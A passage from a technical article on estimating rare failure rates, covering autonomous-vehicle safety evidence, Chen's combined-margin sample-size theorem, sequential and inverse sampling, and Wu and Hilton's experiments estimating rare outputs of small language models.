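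Zhao and colleagues suggest that a confidence of 90% could come from how often similar systems, developed and verified in a similar way, turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini had already calculated how much confidence such a track record justifies. If nothing is known beforehand about the success rate, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one succeeds, so 90% takes eight successes without a failure. For cars, a success would be a design that met the goal of about one death per 9 billion miles. Confirming one such design at 95% confidence would take 27 billion death-free miles, and nobody has eight designs with that record.

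The car's structure is a better source. Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Evidence about these subsystems also needs care, because they can fail either by letting a dangerous maneuver through or by intervening when nothing is wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the records count failures without distinguishing the kinds, even an attempt to use them conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic claims. It can also be hard to tell which kind occurred, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary.

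One death eliminates the saving, as the last column of the table shows. It raises the requirement from 69 million to 1.56 billion miles, more than three times what an ordinary confidence bound would require. This happens because the worst-case prior changes to one in which a car that meets the goal is nearly perfect, with a death rate at the floor, so even one death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe. If the assessor can justify a higher floor of 10^−11, the requirement falls to about 710 million miles. The floor affects the calculation only after a death, so a regulator should ask the developer to justify it before testing starts.

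The method also assumes that miles are independent and that the death rate stays constant. Developers update their software and enter new cities, so Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that changes after driving 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs another 19 million death-free miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. This is because the assessor began with strong confidence that the original met the engineering goal, but is less sure that the new version is no worse.

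No amount of testing can support a claim that the rate is lower than the goal, because the two starting statements give no information about rates below it. An assessor who is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers could never use this method to conclude that it is two hundred times safer.

### What driverless mileage can now resolve

Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million through March, and at the pace between those reports, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. But it drove those miles while carrying paying passengers, so they do not refute Kalra and Paddock's claim that developers cannot collect this evidence before release.

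Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts below follow from its percentages and differences:

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% margin around Waymo's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | ±14% |
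| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | ±22% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | −79% to +192% |

Only the injury rate meets Kalra and Paddock's 20% target, and the airbag rate narrowly misses it. The serious-crash rate is much less precise because it is based on only three crashes, which give a 95% interval for the expected count of 0.6 to 8.8, a factor of 14. But the upper end is still only 15% of the 58 crashes expected from human drivers, so Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, even though it gives only a rough estimate of their rate.

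Waymo's death rate is still unresolved. Its comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's mileage. If its cars had been involved in none, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.10, slightly too high to show that they match human drivers. One death would raise the bound to 1.75. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's human benchmarks cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

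It would be surprising if cars with 95% fewer serious crashes killed more people than human drivers do. But the reduction in deaths can't be calculated from the reduction in serious crashes, because Waymo's cars avoid some types of crash better than others. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Since their mix of crashes is different, the ratio of deaths to injuries for human drivers may not apply to them.

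Results for a single city can also look stronger than they are. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

All these figures come from Waymo, but it takes the crashes from federally required reports and publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The choice of human benchmark affects the size of the reduction more than whether there is one. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction,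 Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

A peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), matches the human data to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. This makes the comparison fairer but limits the conclusion to similar driving. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts raise this limitation because Waymo's cars in the data drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

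## Chen's sample-size rule for a combined margin

In the road tests, the mileage needed for an estimate within 20% grows without limit as cars get safer. A combined margin, which an estimate can meet in either absolute or relative terms, stops that growth, because at very low rates the absolute margin takes over. Xinjia Chen, an electrical engineer at Southern University in Louisiana, worked out how many trials this takes. Chen (2014), in *On Estimation of Finite Population Proportion*, writes the requirement as

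P(|p̂ − p| < εa or |p̂ − p| < εr p) > 1 − δ.

Here p is the true failure rate, p̂ is its estimate, εa is the absolute margin, εr is the relative margin and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The error has to be smaller than εa or εr p, whichever is larger. The two are equal when p = εa/εr, the crossover rate.

With εa = 0.0001 and εr = 0.5, the crossover rate is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If the true rate is 1%, the relative margin applies, so any estimate between 0.5% and 1.5% passes. If the true rate is one in a million, the absolute margin applies, so any estimate below 101 in a million passes, including zero.

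### Why neither margin works alone

An absolute margin of 0.0001 says almost nothing about a rate of one in a million, and it is very expensive at high rates, where nobody needs it. A tester who knows nothing about p has to plan for the worst case, a rate of 50%, where counts vary most. The usual formula for this comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963:

n > ln(2/δ)/(2εa²).

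At 95% confidence this comes to 184 million trials. Chen (2008), in *Multistage Estimation of Bounded-Variable Means*, calls such sample sizes extremely conservative when the true value is close to zero.

Chen notes that no fixed number of trials can guarantee a relative margin unless the tester knows a positive lower limit for the rate. If the rate is low enough, a test of any fixed length will almost always record no failures and give an estimate of zero. That estimate has a relative error of 100%, so it falls outside any smaller margin.

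### The theorem and its proof

Chen's theorem says that the combined requirement holds for every p if εa/εr + εa ≤ 1/2 and

n > εr ln(2/δ) ÷ [(εa + εa εr) ln(1 + εr) + (εr − εa − εa εr) ln(1 − εa εr/(εr − εa))].

The formula is less complicated than it looks. It comes from applying a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality at the crossover rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that the estimate comes out at q or higher, for some q above p, is at most e^(−nD), where

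D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The larger D is, the fewer trials the tester needs. The proof looks for the value of p at which D is smallest:

- Below the crossover rate, the margin stays at εa while p rises. Counts vary more at higher rates, so the bound gets weaker as p approaches the crossover.
- Above the crossover rate, the margin is εr p. As p falls toward the crossover, the expected number of failures falls too, and a given relative margin becomes harder to meet.
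- Underestimates are no harder to control than overestimates at the crossover. It is therefore enough to limit the chance of an overestimate there to δ/2.

The bound is weakest at the crossover, p = εa/εr, so a test that is long enough for that failure rate is long enough for any other. Setting e^(−nD) = δ/2 with this p and q = p + εa, then solving for n, gives the theorem.

Medical statisticians have used the same reasoning. *Discrimination-based sample size calculations for multivariable prognostic models for time-to-event data* calculates sample sizes for studies that estimate D, the paper's measure of how well a model separates patients by risk. The estimate may be off by 0.25 or by 20% of D, whichever needs the smaller sample. The required sample is largest at D = 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, where it is 753 events, so a study of that size is large enough for any value of D.

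Chen states the theorem for sampling without replacement from a finite collection, such as a log of past prompts. Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent draws, and Chen's *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) uses the same crossover bound for them. The inequality also covers scores between 0 and 1, so a judge can grade the severity of each failure instead of only counting failures. Chen's *On Estimation and Optimization of Mean Values of Bounded Variables* (2008) gives a sample-size formula for such scores.

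### A simpler formula

When the crossover rate is small, the last term of D is close to −εr p. Since q = (1 + εr)p at the crossover, D is approximately

p[(1 + εr) ln(1 + εr) − εr].

For moderate εr, the expression in brackets is close to εr²/2 divided by (1 + εr/3). Because p = εa/εr, the product p εr² equals εa εr, and the required number of trials is approximately

n ≈ 2 ln(2/δ)(1 + εr/3)/(εa εr).

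The factor in parentheses corrects for large overestimates being more likely than under a bell curve. It increases the required sample size by 3% with a 10% relative margin and by 17% with a 50% margin.

The number of trials depends mainly on the product of the two margins, so halving either margin roughly doubles it. Under the absolute formula, halving εa quadruples the number of trials. The confidence level matters much less, since raising it from 95% to 99.9% only roughly doubles the number of trials.

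### A worked case

For εa = 0.0001, εr = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the short formula gives about 148,000 trials without its correction and about 172,000 with it. The full theorem gives about 170,430, roughly a thousandth of the 184 million trials the absolute margin alone needs.

Nearly all of the saving comes from giving up absolute precision at high rates. The variance of one trial is 0.25 at a rate of 50% but only about 0.0002 at the crossover, a ratio of 1,250. The actual saving is a factor of about 1,080, and the correction factor accounts for most of the difference. In exchange, the tester accepts that a true rate of 10% may produce an estimate of 6% or 14%, an error 400 times the absolute margin. If the tester already knew that the rate was below one in 5,000, meeting the absolute margin alone would take no more than 170,430 trials.

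The pattern also appears in the exact minimum sample sizes of Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*. Chen proved that, for a given n, the chance of meeting the margin is lowest at one of a finite list of rates, so a computer can check them all. At 95% confidence and with a 10% relative margin as the alternative, the minimum sizes are:

| Absolute margin | Crossover rate | Trials for the absolute margin alone | Trials for the combined margin |
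|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 391 | 391 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9,651 | 3,501 |
| 0.005 | 5% | 38,501 | 7,401 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 960,501 | 38,501 |

In the top row, the crossover is at the failure rate that is hardest to estimate, so adding the relative margin does not reduce the required sample size. In the bottom row, it reduces the sample size by a factor of 25.

These exact sizes also show that the theorem is conservative. For the bottom row it gives about 75,400 trials, nearly twice the true minimum. In the worked case, the chance of missing both margins at the crossover rate is about 0.35%, although the requirement allows 5%. McGrath and Burke's formula, with the crossover as the advance guess, suggests that about 77,000 trials would be enough. A developer who pays for each trial should compute the exact minimum and use the theorem as a quick upper limit.

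### What a clean test certifies

Suppose the 170,430 trials produce no failures. A zero estimate can't meet the relative margin, so the rule guarantees only the absolute margin, that p is below 0.0001. The exact upper confidence bound from the same data is about 0.000018. Over a billion uses, the first bound gives a limit of 100,000 failures and the second a limit of about 17,600.

The combined guarantee is weaker because the tester fixed its margins before seeing any data. It has to hold for a system at the crossover rate, which would produce about 34 failures in this test, and it ignores the good news when none appear. The same happens with other counts. The table gives rates per million uses, with exact one-sided 95% bounds in the last column:

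| Failures in 170,430 trials | Estimated rate | Range under the combined margin | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 18 |
| 17 | 100 | 0 to 200 | 150 |
| 34 | 199 | 99 to 399 | 266 |
| 100 | 587 | 391 to 1,173 | 693 |

The exact bound is lower in every row. The combined margin helps the developer decide how long a test should be, but the developer should report the exact bound once the results are in.

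The test is also longer than certification alone requires. About 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that p is below 0.0001. The other 140,000 are there to provide a usable estimate of p if the system does fail.

The margins also have to suit the regulator's limit. If the limit is one in a million, an absolute margin of 0.0001 is too loose, because it is a hundred times the limit. With the same 50% relative margin, putting the crossover at the limit requires an absolute margin of one in two million and a test of 34 million trials. Certifying only that the failure rate is below the limit takes 3 million trials with no failures.

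### "Or" and "and"

Replacing "or" with "and" in the requirement changes it completely. The error then has to be smaller than both margins, so the harder margin applies at every rate. The table shows how many trials Hoeffding's inequality requires for the worked case's margins at 95% confidence, if the tester knew the true rate:

| True failure rate | Absolute margin | Relative margin | Either ("or") | Both ("and") |
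|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 34 million | 10,000 | 34 million |
| 1 in 5,000 (crossover) | 170,000 | 170,000 | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| 0.1% | 760,000 | 34,000 | 34,000 | 760,000 |
| 1% | 7.3 million | 3,400 | 3,400 | 7.3 million |
| 10% | 66 million | 300 | 300 | 66 million |
| 50% | 184 million | 29 | 29 | 184 million |

The "or" rule needs the most trials at the crossover rate, which is where the "and" rule needs the fewest. Below one in a million, the number of trials in the last column keeps growing, reaching 34 billion at a rate of one in a billion. No test of fixed size could therefore satisfy the "and" rule, which a regulator might choose because it sounds stricter, for every system, and the safest systems would need the longest tests.

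The theorems in *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* join the two margins of the combined requirement with "or". Chen first introduces the requirement with only a comma between the margins, which a reader could take to mean "and".

A weakness of "or" is that readers can't tell which margin the estimate met. A developer who reports a rate "accurate to within 0.0001 or 50%" may have measured the rate well or may have seen no failures at all. This is another reason for developers to publish the number of failures and trials.

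### Testing in stages

A fixed test of 170,430 trials is too long for most systems, because few will have a rate near the crossover. A sequential test checks the results at planned points and stops once they are precise enough. Chen's version turns the combined margin around. Instead of asking which estimates are acceptable for a given true rate, it asks which true rates are acceptable for a given estimate. They lie between

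L = min(p̂ − εa, p̂/(1 + εr)) and U = max(p̂ + εa, p̂/(1 − εr)).

With the margins of the worked case, an estimate of zero gives an interval that ends at 0.0001, and an estimate of 1% gives one from 0.67% to 2%. The test stops when the data rule out everything outside the interval. Chen (2008), in *Estimating the Parameters of Binomial and Poisson Distributions via Multistage Sampling*, gives the rule in terms of exact probabilities. After each stage the tester calculates

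1. the chance of seeing at least this many failures if the true rate were L, and
2. the chance of seeing at most this many if the true rate were U.

If both are small enough, testing stops.

"Small enough" has to allow for the repeated checks, since each one is another opportunity to stop on a misleading result. With s stages there are 2s calculations, and the simplest choice is to divide δ equally among them. For ten stages and 95% confidence, each chance then has to be at most 0.25%. This tester allows for every check before testing begins, unlike a developer who keeps extending a failed test.

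Under that plan, a test with no failures has enough data after about 60,000 trials and stops at the next stage. A system that fails 10% of the time needs only several hundred trials. However, the test is longer in the worst case, because the last of the ten stages comes at about 277,000 trials under Chen's general formula. Dividing δ equally is more cautious than necessary, so Chen recommends computing the true chance of a miss and relaxing the thresholds until that chance just meets the target.

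### How a stopping rule can stop too early

Many simulations use a simpler rule based on the textbook interval. The tester runs a first batch, often of 30 trials, and stops as soon as 1.96 times the estimated standard error is smaller than the margin. Wu and Kawai (2026), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, show that this rule can stop too early when failures are rare. At a true rate of 1%, the first 30 trials have a 74% chance of containing no failure. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the tester stops at once and reports a failure rate of zero.

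Wu and Kawai ran this rule 10,000 times with an absolute margin of 0.01. At a true rate of 1%, it stopped after 147 trials on average, far fewer than the roughly 380 given by the normal approximation, but its estimates still met the margin 99.8% of the time. At 0.1%, it used 37 trials and always met the margin. They explain that these scores are an artifact, because the margin was at least as large as the true rate and an estimate of zero therefore counted as correct.

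Near the crossover, a zero estimate can fail both parts of a combined margin. At a true failure rate of one in 5,000, the first 30 trials produce no failures 99.4% of the time. The resulting estimate of zero has an absolute error of 0.0002 and a relative error of 100%, both outside the margins in the worked case. The rule would therefore give an acceptable estimate less than 1% of the time.

One of Chen's shortcuts has this fault. For small margins, *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* simplifies the stopping condition so that the required number of trials is proportional to p̂(1 − p̂). If the first stage has no failures, the required number is zero and the test stops. Chen shows that the shortcut still works if its tuning constant is small enough, which makes the first stage longer. With the margins of the worked case, the first stage would need at least 30,000 trials, because a shorter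 one could too easily have no failures at a true failure rate of 0.0001. Chen also proposes two modified conditions, each with an extra term. If that term is positive, the test can't stop after only a handful of trials without failures.

### Waiting for a set number of failures

Inverse binomial sampling avoids the problem by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of trials. The tester runs trials until the Nth failure, then estimates the failure rate as N divided by the number of trials. Because relative precision depends on the number of failures, it is about the same at any low rate. Chen (2007) proved in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* that such a rule can guarantee a relative margin with no prior knowledge of the rate, and extended it to scores between 0 and 1.

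Chen's *Multistage Estimation of Bounded-Variable Means* gives a formula for the chance that an estimated failure rate falls outside its error margin when failures are rare. For a 50% margin, the formula gives 4.8% at 21 failures, so 21 are enough for 95% confidence. The normal approximation used for the road tests gave 15. Nearly all of these errors are overestimates, which are safer than underestimates for a failure rate.

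The method can still stop too soon if N is too small. Wu and Kawai tried it with a 10% margin and N set at 50 or 100 failures. At a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate met the margin 51% of the time with N at 50 and 68% with N at 100. The small N, not the method, explains the result for 50 failures, which they describe as severe undercoverage. Fifty failures give a relative standard error of about 14%, so we should expect the estimate to be within 10% about half the time. A 10% margin at 95% confidence takes roughly 384 failures. The same experiments support this figure. A refinement called the Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme used 38,900 trials on average at a rate of 1%, or about 389 failures, and met the margin 94.9% of the time.

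Methods that assume less can need far more trials. Another algorithm in Wu and Kawai's comparison guarantees a relative margin for any score between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.1%, it used an average of 6.4 million trials, about 17 times the number from the normal approximation, and all of its estimates were within 10%.

Waiting for failures also suits rare traits in other fields. *Sample Size under Inverse Negative Binomial Group Testing* recommends it when many items are pooled into each test, because a fixed number of pools might all test negative.

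Waiting for 21 failures is difficult with AI systems because it can take so many trials. It takes about 105,000 trials at the crossover rate of one failure in 5,000, 21 million at one in a million and 21 billion at one in a billion, and the test never ends if the system never fails. Chen's staged test for the combined margin has a last stage, so it always ends, because the absolute margin lets the tester stop once the failure rate is clearly low.

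### Haussler's distance

The combined margin switches abruptly from one kind of error to the other. A distance that David Haussler introduced in learning theory in 1992 blends them smoothly. For two rates r and s and a positive constant ν, it is

|r − s|/(ν + r + s).

If both rates are much smaller than ν, the denominator is nearly constant and the distance measures absolute error. If both are much larger, ν hardly matters and the distance measures relative error. The tester requires the distance between the estimate and the true rate to stay below a chosen number α.

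Haussler's distance is symmetric in r and s, so it treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad when they are off by the same factor. With α = 0.2, an estimate of a high rate may be too high or too low by a factor of up to 1.5. Chen's 50% relative margin allows the same overestimate but accepts an underestimate by a factor of up to 2. Haussler's distance is therefore stricter about underestimates, which make a system look safer than it is.

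With ν = 0.0004, the distance also matches Chen's absolute margin after a test with no failures, since a zero estimate passes only if the true rate is below 0.0001. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this distance gives about 63,000 trials, compared with 170,430 for Chen's rule. It needs fewer trials because it is looser near the crossover, where Chen's margin is hardest to meet. At a true rate of 0.0002, it accepts estimates from 0.000067 to 0.0004, while Chen's rule accepts only those from 0.0001 to 0.0003. Comparing the two rules by test length alone therefore ignores this difference in precision.

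### The empirical Bernstein bound

An empirical Bernstein bound also combines two kinds of error, but the tester doesn't have to choose margins beforehand. In the one-sided version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, the true rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the observed scores. The square-root term grows with the observed failure rate and dominates when there are many failures. The last term doesn't depend on the failures at all. It keeps the bound above zero after a clean test, so the bound can't collapse the way the textbook interval does.

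After 170,430 trials without a failure, V is zero and the empirical Bernstein bound is 51 in a million. This is about half of what the combined margin guarantees, but nearly three times the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. With 100 failures in the same number of trials, the empirical Bernstein bound is 797 in a million, compared with 1,173 for the combined margin and 693 for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the better choice if each trial either passes or fails. The empirical Bernstein bound is more useful when a judge gives each response a severity score between 0 and 1, because the exact binomial calculation doesn't apply to such scores.

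## Four estimators tested on known rare probabilities

All the tests so far draw inputs from the distribution whose failure rate is being estimated, so observing failures can take billions of trials. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by drawing inputs from a proposal distribution that makes failures common, then reweighting the results to estimate the failure rate under the original distribution.

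In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested two such methods on small language models whose rare outputs they had already counted by brute force. They also tested two methods that do not need to find a failure.

### How reweighting works

Let D(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the sum of D(x)F(x) over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

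p = Σ D(x)F(x) = Σ Q(x) · w(x)F(x), where w(x) = D(x)/Q(x).

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from Q, so the tester draws n inputs from Q, scores each failure as w(x) and everything else as zero, and averages the scores. If Q makes an input a thousand times more common, a failure on it scores one thousandth. Over many repetitions, the estimates average to p, as long as Q gives some probability to every input that can fail.

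The average squared score is Σ Q(x)w(x)²F(x), which equals Σ D(x)w(x)F(x). This is p times w̄, the average weight of the failures that occur in ordinary use. Subtracting p² and dividing by n gives the variance of the estimate:

p(w̄ − p)/n.

In plain testing, every weight is 1 and the variance formula becomes p(1 − p)/n. The relative standard error is √((w̄/p − 1)/n), so the estimate is precise when failures have small weights. The ideal proposal draws only failures, in the same proportions as ordinary use. Every weight is then p, the variance is zero, and one trial gives the right answer. But the tester would already have to know p to compute that weight.

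A cruder proposal can still help a lot. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 mentions a certain chemical, and a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a tenth of those prompts and to no others. Its failure rate is then one in a million. For each of 10,000 trials, the tester flips a coin to choose between an ordinary prompt and one that mentions the chemical. About 5,000 prompts mention it, and about 500 of those get harmful answers, each with a weight of roughly 0.00002. The estimate is 500 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of 4.4%. Plain testing would need about 530 million trials for the same precision.

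### A precise estimate that is far too low

Now suppose the same chatbot also fails on every prompt in a dialect that the tester never thought of, which accounts for nine prompts in a million. The true failure rate is then ten in a million. The 5,000 or so ordinary prompts contain 0.045 dialect prompts on average, so about 96% of such tests include none. These tests still give an estimate of about one in a million, with a standard error of 4.4% of that estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 1.09 in a million, far below the true rate. The correct standard error is about a thousand times the one the tester computes.

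In the other 4% of tests, a dialect prompt turns up. Its weight is 2, which raises the estimate to about 201 in a million, or twenty times the true rate. These few tests keep the average over all tests correct, so the method is unbiased even though nearly every estimate it produces is too low. If the tester had used only prompts about the chemical, no test could have found the dialect failure, and the average would be wrong too.

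An error bar from importance sampling is therefore not an upper confidence bound on p. The tester computes it only from observed failures, so it can't account for kinds of failure that the proposal missed. The ordinary prompts in the test do give a valid bound. If 5,000 of them produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06%, or 600 in a million. That is 60 times the true rate, but a regulator can rely on it without trusting the tester's choice of proposal.

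### Small models with known answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Wu and Hilton (2024) used three transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, with one, two and four layers. Given a piece of text, each model assigns a score, called a logit, to each of the 48,262 tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary, then outputs the token with the highest logit. A "failure" in this experiment means that the model outputs one particular target token. The same input always produces the same output, so all the randomness is in the inputs.

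Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, with texts of 21 to 34 tokens. The distributions included hexadecimal strings, random English words, Spanish text, fragments of Python code, and "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by capital letters. Except for a few fixed tokens, each token was drawn independently. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and did not use the other four until the methods were final. The results were similar on both sets of four.

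To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. For each of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, they then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, though two combinations had fewer than 256 such tokens. The estimates are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

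Each estimator had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls per target token. Plain sampling would almost never produce a token whose probability is one in a billion, but it would produce a one-in-100,000 token at least once in about 48% of tests. Wu and Hilton represent plain sampling by a constant guess, which slightly understates how well it would do near the top of the range.

### Two methods that search for failures

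Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS, makes some tokens more likely and others less likely at each position in the text. It works in rounds:

1. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal, which starts out as the original distribution.
2. Use the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit.
3. Average these scores with those from earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight.
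4. Multiply each token's original probability by e^(s/T), where s is its score, and rescale the results so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1.
5. Repeat for 256 rounds, and average the reweighted estimates from all of them.

The constant T is called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the proposal on the highest-scoring tokens, while a high one keeps it close to the original distribution. ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, adjusting the two positions separately cannot capture this.

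Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, scores whole texts. Its proposal multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(L/T), where L is the target's logit for that text. MHIS can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible texts. At each step it picks a random position and uses the gradient to choose a candidate replacement token, an idea Wu and Hilton adapted from a method for jailbreaking chatbots. It then accepts or rejects the replacement by a rule that makes the walk, in the long run, visit each text in proportion to its probability under the proposal. MHIS discards the first third of the walk because those texts still depend on the starting point.

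The weights in MHIS contain an unknown constant, which Wu and Hilton estimate from the same walk. MHIS then counts each visited text as e^(−L/T) and divides the total for texts that produced the target by the total for all visited texts. Ordinary texts have low logits, so they add heavily to the denominator. If the walk visits too few of them, the denominator is too small, so MHIS can also overestimate the probability. Wu and Hilton found, however, that most of its error came from other steps.

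### Two methods that extrapolate

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record its internal numbers and extrapolate to the rare event. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation.

Gaussian Logit Difference, or GLD, is the simpler one. For each input, it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates how often the gap should fall to zero or below. Small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimate. An average gap of five standard deviations gives a probability of one in 3.5 million, while an average of six gives one in a billion.

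In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) explains that the team first modeled the logits as bell curves, but these fitted the middle of the data better than the tails. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) builds on that attempt. It records the 512 numbers that the model computes just before the logits and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated. It then finds the direction in which the smallest change would make the model output the target, and splits each record into the distance along that direction and everything else.

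QLD then combines the first part of every record with the second part of every other. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. A sorting trick makes the count fast. The gain is largest when both parts contribute equally to the rare event. In that case, for a probability of one in a billion, QLD needs about 32,000 real runs to find a synthetic failure. If one part matters twice as much as the other, it needs about 100,000, and if only one part matters, it needs a billion, no fewer than plain sampling.

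Combining the parts freely assumes that they are independent. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual one time in a thousand. If the parts are independent, the probability is one in a million, but if they always become unusual together, it is one in a thousand. The rescaling only removes correlation, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its accuracy improved and then leveled off below that of the importance samplers, which suggests that the independence assumption was the cause.

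*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trade-off in two methods for testing AI agents on tasks they rarely complete. One method breaks a task into subtasks, and the other uses help from a human expert as a proxy for the agent's own success. Both methods reduce variance compared with plain sampling but introduce bias.

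### Results

The table shows the typical factor by which each method missed the true probability. These factors come from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The methods rank in the same order on the paper's main score, a loss that also depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the truth.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
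| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, and GLD did barely better than the constant guess. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton explain this by saying that larger models depend more on how tokens interact, which ITGIS ignores.

The errors behind these averages varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS was off by a factor of 2.7 on prompts that listed letters paired with words, while ITGIS was off by a factor of 8.5. On Spanish text, ITGIS was off by a factor of 6.4 and MHIS by a factor of 9.0, and even QLD did better than MHIS. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities would have no sure way to choose the better method.

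The comparison also depends on how many kinds of failure the tester cares about. ITGIS and MHIS need new model calls for each target token, about 17 million in all for 256 tokens (not counting the part of the walk that MHIS discards), while QLD and GLD use the same 65,536 calls for every token. Plain sampling can also reuse its runs across tokens. In 17 million runs, a one-in-a-million token would appear about 17 times, giving a relative standard error of 24%, much better than anything in the table. A one-in-a-billion token would still almost certainly not appear.

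However, the two importance samplers are fairly basic. ARC's summary of the experiment, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, says that more advanced sampling methods might have done better. The researchers did not try them because they were more interested in extrapolation.

### A correction fitted to known answers

All of these figures come from corrected estimates. The methods often gave a zero estimate, which is infinitely wrong as a ratio, so Wu and Hilton replaced every raw estimate x with

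ax^c + b.

They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution so that the corrected estimates fit the known probabilities as closely as possible. GLD used a different formula with four constants, also fitted to the known probabilities. For each token, they fitted the constants on all the other tokens, so that no correction was tested on a token used to fit it.

This is a fair way to compare methods, but a real audit could not use it. The constant b replaces a zero estimate with a small positive number based on the other known probabilities. An auditor estimating how likely a chatbot is to help with a poison does not have 255 similar failures with known probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so a zero estimate would stay at zero.

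The constant guess benefits from the same knowledge. Since every true probability lies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, a guess of one in ten million is never off by more than a factor of 100. An auditor doesn't know the range in advance, and the true rate might be one in a thousand or one in a quadrillion.

Wu and Hilton also used known probabilities to choose the temperatures, trying nine values on 100 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. An auditor could imitate this step more easily, because measuring probabilities of that size takes far fewer runs. The auditor would still have to assume that a temperature suited to fairly rare failures also suits much rarer ones.

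The failure in this experiment, a single output token, is also easier to define than most. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could just block that token with a filter. They worry about failures that involve long responses or actions in the outside world. The experiment's prompts consist of independently drawn tokens, unlike real prompts.

### Why estimate without finding a failure?

ITGIS and MHIS, the two importance sampling methods, can give a positive estimate only if they find an input that fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. Treating the bits as fair coin flips gives 2^−256, or about 10^−77, without any search.

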